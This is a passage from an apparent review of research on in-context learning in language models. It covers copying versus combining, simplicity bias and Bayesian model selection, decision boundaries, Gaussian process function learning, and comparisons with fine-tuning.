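| | Real passages that define a term and then use it | 1% |
| | Synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for them | 99% |
| SmolLM2-360M | Penalty on attention to the conflicting ending | 0%, 0% |
| | Synthetic documents, some answers not shown beforehand | 71%, 84% |
| | Synthetic documents, every answer's endings shown beforehand | 65%, 77% |

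The synthetic documents made up only 3% of the training text. In the larger model, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to almost zero within the first 50 million tokens, of which about 1.5 million were synthetic. Real passages with definitions had no such effect, so definitions alone were not enough.

Suppressing the copying was not enough either. The penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied form reduced their attention to the conflicting ending from about 0.33 to below 0.01. The smaller model's P(copy) ended at 0.56–0.57, close to indifference, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

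The last two rows of the table were surprising. In one set of synthetic documents, every combination the model had to produce had already appeared with another invented word, so the model could have answered by copying the endings. It still learned to build combinations that the test prompts did not show. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned this by answering queries using definitions that hold only within one document, whether or not the combination was new.

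The models learned a narrow skill. Yang and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same kinds of documents. All five then wrote the missing form on at least 91% of prompts, but none met the criterion for improvement on other tests of combining. On one of these tests, which asks for sequences of commands, OLMo-2-7B lost 17–22 percentage points. Training SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises based on real documents instead made it better at using made-up class labels but did not change its performance on the word endings.

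The order of the stages also depends on the training. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, control by the requested value was not the first stage to appear. Accuracy passed chance within 20 steps and 90% within 50.

### Scale or training data?

Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many patterns that follow simple rules, and that only larger models pick them up and use them in context. They infer the role of size from a comparison of three language models, and the role of data from small transformers trained on artificial prompts. Neither experiment varied the amount of rule-like structure in ordinary text.

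Size can't be the whole explanation, since in Yang and colleagues' results OLMo-2-7B went from copying to combining without any change in size. The amount of training may account for part of the difference between families. The Pythia runs end at about 300 billion tokens, before the point where OLMo-2-7B changed. But a model trained on more text doesn't always copy less. Amber-7B still preferred the copied form after 1.3 trillion tokens, with a P(copy) of 0.72, while Comma, a model of similar size, reached 0.06 with 1 trillion. The two models were trained on different text, and other parts of their training may also differ.

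The clearest evidence for the effect of training data comes from the synthetic documents, because Yang and colleagues kept the model, the schedule and 97% of the text the same. Wen and colleagues got a related result in a preliminary experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model on a single task. They chose parts of its original training text according to whether the model had become better or worse at their arithmetic test while training on them. Further training on the parts where it had improved kept the model doing the arithmetic, and further training on the parts where it had become worse kept it continuing the count.

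Training on suitable structure may also explain why simple examples sometimes help, even though they lowered accuracy in most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers learned to build the answer to a calculation from its parts when their training prompts showed those parts before the whole calculation.

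Model size still affects copying, but not always in the same direction. Copying fell with size in three of Yang and colleagues' model families, and in Wen and colleagues' tests the 32-billion-parameter model followed the task more often than the 7-billion-parameter one. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest were four times as resistant to false claims in the prompt as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary words from it.

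The evidence therefore favours training data as the more direct cause, with size affecting how readily a model learns from it. A stronger test would train models of several sizes on the same amount of text and vary how much of that text requires applying definitions given earlier in the document. It would then use both the partial exposure test and the test with word endings on each model, because a model that can ignore an irrelevant feature may still be unable to combine two relevant ones.

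## When models prefer the simpler explanation, and why

Training data also largely determines whether a transformer follows Occam's razor, preferring the simpler of two patterns that fit its prompt equally well. Deora and colleagues tested for this preference with artificial data, in which "simpler" has an exact meaning.

### Data that fit two classes of pattern

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. The order of the chain is the number of previous symbols the probabilities can depend on. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which only the most recent of the last three symbols affects the probabilities, so a sequence from an order-1 chain fits both classes.

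Deora and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of 300 symbols from random chains over an alphabet of three. Each chain was equally likely to have order 1 or order 3. They then gave the model sequences from new chains and compared its next-symbol probabilities with two sets of counts. For a sequence ending in "bca", the order-1 counts include the symbols that followed every earlier "a", and the order-3 counts include only those that followed every earlier "bca". Each three-symbol combination occurs about eleven times on average, so the order-3 counts are much noisier. The transformer's predictions matched the order-1 counts on order-1 sequences and the order-3 counts on order-3 sequences.

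They ran a similar test with linear regression. Each label was a weighted sum of the input's d features, where d was 10 or 20. In the simple class, only the first half of the features affected the label. When the prompt has at least d/2 examples but fewer than d, weights from either class can reproduce every label in it, but the two solutions generally predict different labels for a new input. The transformer's predictions were clearly closer to those of the solution that used half of the features. Its training had started with a few features and gradually added more, which could have biased it toward simple tasks. Without this curriculum, it developed the same preference, but more slowly.

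### Why the larger class loses

The explanation lies in the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a whole class of patterns gives to the data. For chains of order s, it is an average over every chain in the class:

P(X | order s) = ∫ P(X | chain) × P(chain | order s) d(chain)

Two classes fit equally well if the best chain in each gives the sequence X the same probability. The average probability across each class can still differ, because the larger class contains many more chains that fit badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the same effect in scientific models, where a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it may give little to the ones that occurred.

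For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the logarithm of this average is approximately

log P(X | order s) ≈ log P(X | best chain of order s) − [V^s(V − 1)/2] × log T

An order-s chain has V^s possible contexts, each with V − 1 free probabilities. T observations are enough to estimate a probability to within roughly 1/√T, so only about that fraction of its possible values fits the data well. The logarithm of 1/√T is −½ log T, and the penalty contains one such term for every free probability.

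Take an alphabet of two symbols and a sequence of 300 from an order-1 chain. Order 1 has 2 free probabilities and order 3 has 8, so the penalties, in natural logarithms (nats), are

order 1: (2/2) × ln 300 ≈ 5.7

order 3: (8/2) × ln 300 ≈ 22.8

The difference is 3 × ln 300, or about 17 nats. The best order-3 chain will fit slightly better by chance, because each extra free probability adds about half a nat to the fit on average. Subtracting 3 nats for the six extra probabilities leaves 14 nats, or odds of about a million to one in favour of order 1.

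These odds are far too high, because the approximation drops terms that don't grow with T, and at 300 symbols they still matter. With two symbols and a uniform prior, the average has an exact value. A context that occurs n times, and is followed by the symbol 1 on k of them, contributes a factor of

1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that both symbols are equally likely whatever came before. The two order-1 contexts then occur about 150 times each, and the eight order-3 contexts about 37 times each. The expected advantage of order 1 is about 5.3 nats, or odds of roughly 200 to 1. The approximation is too large mainly because it uses ln 300 for every probability, although the data for each order-3 context amount to only 37 symbols.

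The preference is still strong, and it grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. With three symbols, as in the experiments, order 3 has 48 extra free probabilities instead of the 6 it has with two symbols, and the exact calculation gives odds of hundreds of thousands to one. If the sequence comes from an order-3 chain, the better fit of order 3 eventually outweighs the penalty, because the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with log T.

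The model can prefer the simpler class without giving it a higher prior. In the film and restaurant prompt, only the prior could separate the rules, but here the two orders have equal priors and the difference comes from averaging over the chains within each order. Put another way, each chain in the larger class starts with a smaller share of that class's prior.

The regression test is an even clearer case. It has 20 features and 15 examples. If the labels depended on all 20 features, a rule that uses only the first ten would almost never fit them, because ten weights can't generally reproduce 15 arbitrary numbers. So if the first ten features do reproduce noiseless labels exactly, a Bayesian learner should be certain that the task belongs to the smaller class.

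### The preference depends on the training mixture

Deora and colleagues also trained transformers on order-3 chains alone. Given an order-1 sequence, these models still made order-3 predictions. Models trained only on order-2 chains, and regression models trained only on tasks that used all the features, likewise kept to the class they were trained on. If transformers had a general preference for simple patterns, it should have appeared here too. The Bayesian account explains why it didn't, since a learner trained only on the larger class has no smaller class to prefer.

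The model learned to prefer order-1 counts where they applied, even when only a tenth of the training sequences came from order-1 chains. A large share of order-1 sequences made order-3 prediction harder to learn, and the model then tended to use order-1 counts even on order-3 sequences. Larger training batches reduced this problem.

The model's behaviour on orders outside its training also suggests that it chooses between classes it was trained on. After training on orders 1 and 3, it made order-3 predictions on order-4 sequences. On order-2 sequences, its predictions did not follow order 1, which was too simple, but it was unclear whether they followed order 2 or order 3.

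*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) argues that choosing between classes is harder than finding the right parameters within one, because the model must track each class's probability while averaging over the parameters inside it. It also warns that experimenters may mistake pattern matching on surface statistics for a choice between classes unless they control how the data are generated and can compute the exact Bayesian answer.

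### Copying the first bit or taking a majority

Deora and colleagues tested whether the preference extends to a language model trained on ordinary text by giving GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits, each labeled 0 or 1. The simple rule copied the first bit, while the complex rule took a majority vote among three bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. When both rules fitted every example, GPT-4's answers matched the first bit on queries where the rules disagreed. Its answers agreed more with the majority vote when the examples contradicted the first-bit rule.

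This is weak evidence about language models in general because it comes from one model, one pair of rules and 50 prompts. At that sample size, an agreement rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The simple rule also always used the first bit, and Allen and colleagues found that models tend to favour whichever feature comes first in a description. Testing a simple rule that copies the fourth bit would separate the effect of simplicity from that of position.

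Averaging over classes also explains less here than it does for Markov chains. With five bits, 5 rules copy one bit and 10 take a majority of three. If one rule in each class fits the examples and the classes have equal priors, the odds are only 2 to 1 in favour of copying. With seven bits, there are 7 and 35 such rules, and the odds are 5 to 1. Any stronger preference must come from GPT-4's prior, perhaps because copying is far more common in text than majority votes among bits.

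In the prompts that contradict the first-bit rule, as Deora and colleagues describe them, every label is the opposite of the first bit of its string, and so is the correct answer to the query. GPT-4 could therefore have scored perfectly on these prompts by answering with the opposite of the first bit, without learning the majority rule.

### Next-token prediction as compression

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, give a more general reason to expect simple patterns, based on data compression. An efficient description of a dataset D first describes the process p that generated it and then encodes the data using that process. Its length in bits is

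K(p) − log₂ p(D)

K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of p, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The second term is small when p predicts the data well, so the shortest total description balances simplicity against fit. However, no general method can compute K(p).

Prequential coding, which Lovering and colleagues used to measure extractability, avoids this problem. Encoding each item takes −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave it after seeing the earlier ones, so the total length is

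L = Σ −log₂ p(next item | all earlier items)

Suppose a learner estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of items so far + 2). It gives the items in the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Their product is 1/5, so encoding the sequence takes 2.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for a learner that always answers 1/2. The code is short when a learner finds the pattern early, and longer when it has to estimate many parameters, because its first predictions are then poor.

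The same sum, taken over a sequence, is the next-token loss that developers minimise when they train a language model. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that this training favours models that find simple, accurate patterns in their context, even though the loss has no explicit term for simplicity.

For a Bayesian learner, the prequential code length is also the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, because the probabilities of successive items multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence. In the two-symbol example, an order-3 learner needs about 8.9 nats more than a predictor that uses the true probabilities, and an order-1 learner needs about 3.6 nats more, which gives the same 5.3-nat difference as before. The complexity penalty is therefore the extra code length from the inaccurate predictions a learner makes while still estimating its parameters.

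Elmoznino and colleagues tested the theory by changing what the model had to predict in training. The usual version predicted the label of a new input. The control predicted the label of an input that had already appeared in the context, so it only had to fit known data. To stop the control from looking up the answer, they made both versions compress the context into a short list of numbers before predicting.

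The two versions generalised equally well with long contexts, but the usual version did better with short ones. Its advantage was small on linear regression and larger on sums of sine waves and a task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a separate test on noisy curves with 15 points, the control fitted needlessly complicated polynomials, while the usual version fitted simpler ones. The architecture and training data were the same, so this is direct evidence that predicting new items encourages simplicity.

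The theory doesn't guarantee that a model will find a simple pattern on an unfamiliar task, because training shortens the code only on average over the training tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules of their Mastermind task and a series of guesses with their scores. GPT-4 predicted the next score worse than a baseline that used only how often each score had occurred so far. A far smaller transformer trained on many Mastermind games did much better.

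### What counts as simple

How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. In code, detecting a final exclamation mark takes one line, while detecting sentiment takes a large program or a trained model. By that measure, GPT-3 used the more complex rule when it followed sentiment rather than punctuation. But if training has already given a model a representation of sentiment, a rule based on sentiment may need very little further description.

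Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the same idea to networks that learn through their weights. They, too, note that the length of a rule's description depends on what the learner already knows. In their account, a learner chooses the rule with the smallest total of

description length + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples and the second term measures how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the true process does. If a complex rule takes 200 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example (invented figures), the learner should switch to it after 2,000 examples.

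One test of this theory used images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue, and its shape was more complex but more reliable. Small watermarks provided further information, but only to a network that had memorised many of them. The theory predicts that networks rely on colour when they have little data, shape when they have more, and watermarks when they have more still. The networks' choices followed this order. More data can therefore make a network more robust at first, by ruling out a simple shortcut, and less robust later, by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

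When the demonstrations fit two rules equally well, the more complex rule has no advantage, so on this account a model should keep whichever rule is simpler for it until an example distinguishes them. But the account can't predict the choice in advance without an independent measure of what is simple for the model. Otherwise, "simple" may just mean whichever feature the model turned out to prefer.

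### Do models give the simplest explanation in words?

Most of the experiments so far inferred a preference from predictions. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked language models to write out their explanations. Their questions describe a hierarchy of invented categories with some facts missing, and the model has to propose facts that explain a list of observations. A small example, with different invented words, looks like this:

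```
Every mib is a tark. Every sool is a tark.
Ana is a mib. Ben is a sool. Cal is a tark.
Observed: Ana is loud. Ben is loud. Cal is loud.
```

The simplest explanation is "every tark is loud". Saying that every mib is loud, every sool is loud and Cal is loud also accounts for everything, but it takes three hypotheses. Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and as strongly correct if it matches the simplest explanation exactly. They also give it a quality score:

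quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer

A statement is used once each time it appears in the proof of an observation. In the example, "every tark is loud" is used three times and each alternative once, so the longer answer scores 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

The experiment covered seven models, with 100 questions for each condition. When one fact was missing and the hierarchy had a single level, all the models scored above 80% on both measures of correctness. Accuracy fell as the hierarchy grew deeper. With several missing facts, going from one level to two reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% in every model except GPT-4o. At four levels, all the models explained the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation.

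GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest reasoning models in the test, did better than Llama 3 70B but had the same weakness. On shallow hierarchies, they explained the observations almost every time but gave the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and this gap widened as the hierarchies got deeper. Typical errors included adding a redundant rule for a subcategory, restating an observation as its own explanation, and reversing a relation, as in "all mammals are cats".

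Eight worked examples of the same depth as the question improved simplicity scores on questions with three and four levels, while single-level examples made little difference. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on questions of this kind raised strong accuracy by 11 percentage points on questions with one level but only 1.5 points on those with four.

Some of the gap may come from the instructions. The sample prompts in Sun and Saparov's paper instruct the model to produce hypotheses that explain all the observations, but not to produce as few as possible, so a model that adds a true but redundant rule has followed the prompt. When Sun and Saparov checked their quality score against human judgement, however, they explicitly told the annotators to prefer concise hypotheses. The difference in instructions can't account for reversed relations or invented categories, which are errors of reasoning.

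These results are compatible with those on Markov chains. A model that predicts the next symbol can average over many explanations without identifying any of them. The small transformers had also been trained on vast numbers of sequences from the same two classes. To write an answer, a model has to find one set of hypotheses among dozens of facts and name it. A model that prefers simpler explanations when predicting therefore may not state the simplest one in a written answer.

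### Short and ambiguous contexts

The Bayesian argument also assumes that a model can weigh all the explanations that remain possible. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, tested this assumption with about 12,000 hidden Markov models built from shared parts, which let them compare a transformer's prediction with the exact Bayesian prediction at every position.

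The transformers matched the ideal prediction on the first few symbols, diverged from it while the context was still short, and moved closer again as it became clear which process had produced the sequence. Larger models made smaller errors, but the temporary rise in error appeared in all four sizes. Training on more short sequences did not significantly improve the results. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that a transformer does about the same amount of computation for every symbol, although averaging over many possible processes takes more computation than following one.

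They then built a predictor that samples several possible processes, makes a prediction for each, and averages the results. Using more samples brought small models closer to the ideal. With five samples, a model with 1.1 million parameters did about as well as an ordinary one with 6.3 million, but the method made the largest model worse.

Underspecified demonstrations create this kind of ambiguity, so Bayes' rule may describe a model's choice less accurately in those cases than when the task is clear. Gagnon and colleagues measured only the size of the error, so their measurements don't show whether the transformers gave simple processes too much weight or too little.

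### Recalling a known task or inferring a new one

A model's preference between two patterns matters only if it can learn either one in context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied when a transformer can solve tasks that were not in its training. Each task was a regression defined by eight weights, and the model saw up to 16 noisy examples of it in context. They varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million.

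They compared each model with two ideal predictors. One considers only the training tasks and averages them according to how well each explains the examples:

estimated weights = Σ p(task i | examples) × weights of task i

The other predictor is ridge regression, which treats any set of weights as possible. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor. It did very well on those tasks but badly on new ones, because it could only answer with a mixture of tasks it had seen. With 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including ones halfway between two training tasks.

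The change happened between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks moved the model towards recall below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small model wider or deeper raised it.

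Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, because the best predictor for the training distribution is the one that recalls tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that it is Bayesian once the prior includes a preference for simple strategies. A predictor that recalls tasks has to store every one of them, so its description gets longer as the number of tasks D increases. A general method such as ridge regression stays the same length. After N training steps, they write the log-odds in favour of recall as

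η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much better recall predicts the training data, and the last term is the penalty for recall's extra complexity. The complexity estimates come from compressing the code and data for each predictor with standard compression programs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformer's behaviour.

Early in training, when N is small, the model uses the simpler general method. As N grows, the evidence for recall accumulates and can outweigh the penalty for its complexity, which explains why some models first learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability. Adding tasks delays this change because it makes recall more complex and reduces its advantage in prediction.

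Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification task and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn. With three fitted constants per setting, it explained 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions and matched 92% of the classification models' predictions. The fits are close, but the formula covers only two strategies, and the researchers tested it only on sequences from the training tasks.

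The two studies got conflicting results for models trained on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that longer training kept moving these models closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in the urn task, models drifted slowly towards recall even when task diversity was high. Under their formula, recall can take extremely long to take over, so a training run of practical length might never reach that point.

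Larger models favoured recall in both studies. In the formula, widening the network reduces the complexity penalty. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger versions of Chronos, a time series forecasting model, preferred simpler continuations more consistently than smaller versions did. This result concerns the simplicity of the continuation, while the earlier ones concern the simplicity of the model's strategy, so they don't necessarily conflict. A large network may have room for an elaborate strategy that covers thousands of tasks and still produce a simple continuation for a given series.

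It is unclear where a language model stands relative to such a threshold because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed way to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them. The answer may also differ between domains. For example, GPT-4 succeeds with only the most common cipher shifts, which looks like recall, but a model has to infer the pattern to combine invented word endings.

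## Numerical tasks, and the same examples used for fine-tuning

There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100, so an experimenter can test a model on all of them, whereas a test with reviews can only sample the possible inputs. The experimenter puts each pair after the same demonstrations and plots the model's answers on a grid. The plot shows the model's whole decision boundary, which is the line or lines separating the inputs it puts in one class from those it puts in the other. It can reveal a rule that the experimenter didn't think of, while h-accuracy compares only two chosen features.

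In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew maps of this kind with 2,500 points each. They gave six models 128 labelled points from two classes that a straight line could separate. All six maps, including GPT-4o's, were fragmented, with patches of one class inside the other. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this fragmentation. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations about as it did for two standard classifiers.

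Some of the patches may be places where the model finds the two classes almost equally likely. When the researchers stored Llama 2 7B's weights at lower precision, the answers that changed were mostly those where each class had a probability of about 50%. A map of probabilities is therefore more informative than a map of answers, because it shows where the classes are nearly tied.

### Rows, columns and the diagonal

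Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, mapped the probabilities for all 10,000 pairs. In their task, a straight line divides the pairs into two classes with the nonsense labels "Baz" and "Rud". A short prompt, with an invented format and numbers, might look like this:

```
Input: 12 85    Label: Baz
Input: 74 31    Label: Rud
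Input: 12 40    Label:
```

Their main model was Llama-3-8B, with up to 200 demonstrations per class. Even the longest prompt therefore showed only 4% of the possible pairs.

The maps showed two biases, which were clearest with few demonstrations. The model tended to extend a demonstration's label to other pairs with the same first or second number, which produced stripes along the rows and columns of the grid. In the prompt above, this bias favours "Baz", because 12 has already appeared with that label. The model also favoured a diagonal boundary, which separates pairs according to which number is larger.

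The stripes suggest that the model was partly matching symbols, since 13 should be almost as informative as 12 to a learner that treats numbers as quantities. They also resemble the similarity-based generalisation from context that Chan and colleagues found in small transformers.

To measure the biases, Confavreux and colleagues varied the angle of the true boundary. At 0° only the second number matters, at 90° only the first does, and at 45° the label depends on which number is larger. Llama-3-8B was more accurate at these three angles than at others. That alone is weak evidence of a bias, because a rule that uses one number may be easier to learn. The direction of the errors is more specific evidence. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the model's answers, the line's angle was too large for a true boundary at 30° and too small for one at 60°, so both errors were towards 45°.

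Traces of both biases remained at 200 demonstrations per class, when accuracy had levelled off. Suppose a learner knows the boundary is a straight line through the middle of the grid. Each of the 400 demonstrations rules out the angles on one side of its direction from the middle, and these directions are on average 180/400 = 0.45° apart. The gap that contains the true angle averages about twice that, because a wide gap is more likely to contain it than a narrow one. By this rough calculation, an ideal learner would know the angle to within about a degree, which leaves little room for either bias. If a model still favours the diagonal at that point, it is also considering boundaries that are not straight lines.

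Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, showed the same biases as Llama, with the same stripes and diagonal, although several newer and larger models learned the task less well than Llama-3-8B. Replacing the numbers with adjectives ordered from "abysmal" to "amazing" made learning much slower and the biases weaker. This suggests that the biases depend partly on how familiar the comparison is, since comparing two numbers is more common than comparing two adjectives on a scale of praise.

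### When the label order becomes the rule

Strictly alternating labels had a far larger effect. When each "Baz" example was followed by a "Rud" example, Llama-3-8B continued the alternation by answering "Baz" to every query, even for pairs that the prompt had labelled "Rud". This happened with all ten sets of demonstrations. A repeating pattern of eight labels had little or no detectable effect.

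The prompt in this experiment has an ambiguity that is easy to overlook. The dividing line and the rule "alternate the labels" both explain all 400 labels, and alternation is simpler to describe. A learner that considers the order of the demonstrations has no reason to dismiss alternation, since such a regular pattern would almost never occur by chance. Alternating labels to keep them balanced therefore adds a rival rule to the test, which shuffling the demonstrations removes.

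### Fine-tuning on the same pairs

For each number of examples, Confavreux and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the same pairs. Accuracy on the full grid was similar with both methods and rose at a similar rate. The fine-tuned model was more confident in its answers. It also did better at 0°, 45° and 90°, but its errors showed a weaker pull towards the diagonal. The biases that the two methods share probably come from the pretrained model they both start from. The researchers suggest that changing the weights weakens biases from pretraining. The size of the difference may depend on the fine-tuning settings, which they could not explore exhaustively.

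The two methods produced quite different activations inside the model. The researchers recorded the activations for each of the 10,000 pairs at every layer and measured how similar they were from pair to pair. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers pointed in two opposite directions, one for each label, so much of the information about the particular numbers had disappeared. With demonstrations in the prompt, the activations still varied from input to input in every layer.

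Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the collapse but did not prevent it.

Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this collapse may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well. It did no visible harm in their own task, where both methods reached similar accuracy. They predict that it will make the model worse at learning further tasks, but did not test this. They describe the link between the activations and the biases as a correlation.

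Fine-tuning on the same examples does not necessarily smooth the decision boundary either. When Zhao, Nguyen and Grover fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 128 points from its prompt, the boundary stayed fragmented. Fine-tuning on 1,000 other classification tasks, each with its own demonstrations in the prompt, taught the model how to learn such tasks from context, and its boundaries on new tasks became smoother.

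### Functions drawn from Gaussian processes

When a model predicts numbers instead of classifying pairs, we can see what sort of curve it expects between the points it has seen, rather than where it draws a line between classes. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues studied this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions.

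A Gaussian process has a kernel, a formula for how strongly a function's values at two inputs are correlated, given the distance d between them. The researchers used a rough kernel (Matérn ½) and a smooth one (the squared exponential). In their simplest form, the correlations are

rough: exp(−d)

smooth: exp(−d²/2)

At a distance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.905 under the rough kernel and 0.995 under the smooth one, so functions from the rough kernel are jagged, while those from the smooth kernel change gradually. Increasing another setting, the length scale, stretches a function horizontally and makes it easier to predict. If the kernel is known, Gaussian process regression gives the best possible prediction, so it serves as an ideal learner for comparison.

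Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions from each kernel, with length scales of 1 and 8, and added noise to the outputs. Each prompt listed up to 49 inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output at a new input. They tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The errors fell with more demonstrations and generally approached those of the ideal learner. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest one, but the largest did not significantly improve on it. Results were similar for functions of up to four inputs.

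The errors were also well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest known input, but that is a weak baseline. With the reported settings, the noise has the same variance as the functions, so copying the nearest output also copies a lot of noise. Always answering 0, the average over all the functions, would do at least as well. The closeness to the ideal learner is better evidence, but it does not extend to every model family. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter model ever beat the copying baseline, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

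### An apparent preference for rough functions

To identify the models' inductive biases, the researchers computed how probable each prediction was under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under the rough kernel and least probable under the smooth one, whichever kernel had produced the data. People seem to expect smooth functions, so this looked like a real difference between people and language models.

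Akata and colleagues then found that the measure itself favours rough kernels. When they replaced the language models with Gaussian processes with known kernels, predictions made with the smooth kernel were still more probable under the rough one.

The reason is that a rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between the known points, so it penalises a miss less. If a prediction misses a kernel's best guess by r, and the kernel's uncertainty has standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

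−ln σ − r²/(2σ²)

Suppose a prediction differs by 0.1 from each kernel's best guess, and σ is 0.02 for the smooth kernel and 0.1 for the rough one (invented figures). The smooth kernel scores 3.9 − 12.5 = −8.6, and the rough one scores 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8. The rough kernel scores much higher, although the prediction is equally far from both best guesses.

As a correction, the researchers added the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions and estimated its size from the data. In some cases, depending on the functions in the prompt, the models' predictions then became more probable under smoother kernels. The correction therefore removes the general preference for the rough kernel. Within the smooth kernel, there is still a preference for short length scales, which is a bias toward functions that are hard to predict. This remaining preference should be interpreted with some caution, because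 a short length scale also widens the uncertainty between points, and the correction only reduces that problem. Applying the corrected measure to Gaussian processes with known length scales would show whether it recovers them.

With three or four inputs, the uncorrected measure favoured the smooth kernel instead. This could mean that models expect more regularity with more inputs, as the researchers suggest, but the same flaw in the measure might also explain the reversal. Demonstrations are further apart with more dimensions, and at long distances the smooth kernel has the lower correlation. At a distance of 3, the formulas above give 0.05 for the rough kernel and 0.01 for the smooth one. The smooth kernel can then be the more uncertain of the two.

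### Shifting the bias with further training

The researchers next trained small add-on weights on functions from the smooth kernel with a length scale of 8. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the correct outputs with reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions close to those outputs. Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions closer to the ideal learner's. The table gives the average log-likelihood per prediction under the smooth kernel, before and after 2,000 training steps. Less negative values mean a better fit to that kernel.

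| Parameters | Test functions | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| | Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| | Rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning raised the likelihood in all four rows, while supervised fine-tuning raised it in only one. Akata and colleagues take this as some evidence that supervised fine-tuning memorises its training data and reinforcement learning generalises. The third row doesn't fit that explanation well, because the larger model got worse after supervised fine-tuning even on the kind of function it was trained on.

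The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of bias. A model would average −6,390 if it missed by about 113 standard deviations on every prediction, or by far more on a few. A few extreme errors probably dominate the average, so training may have raised it by removing them. The researchers offer a similar explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, whose predictions became more probable under every kernel after training.

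Other work disputes the general contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind this contrast used different training conditions, and that some trained models only briefly or without long worked reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalise at least as well as reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable.

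### From numbers to text

Learning from the prompt and fine-tuning led to similar accuracy on number pairs, but the gap between them is very large on some text tasks. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either placed documents in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on the same documents.

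One dataset contained sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. In the test, the model had to choose which of four names matched the description. Accuracy was almost perfect when the sentences were in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on them, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

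Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored below chance on reversed facts, which points to a bias, because a model that had merely failed to learn them would guess. The training data included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model preferred those names on every question. The gap was smaller on statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to choose between "less" and "more" for the reversed version.

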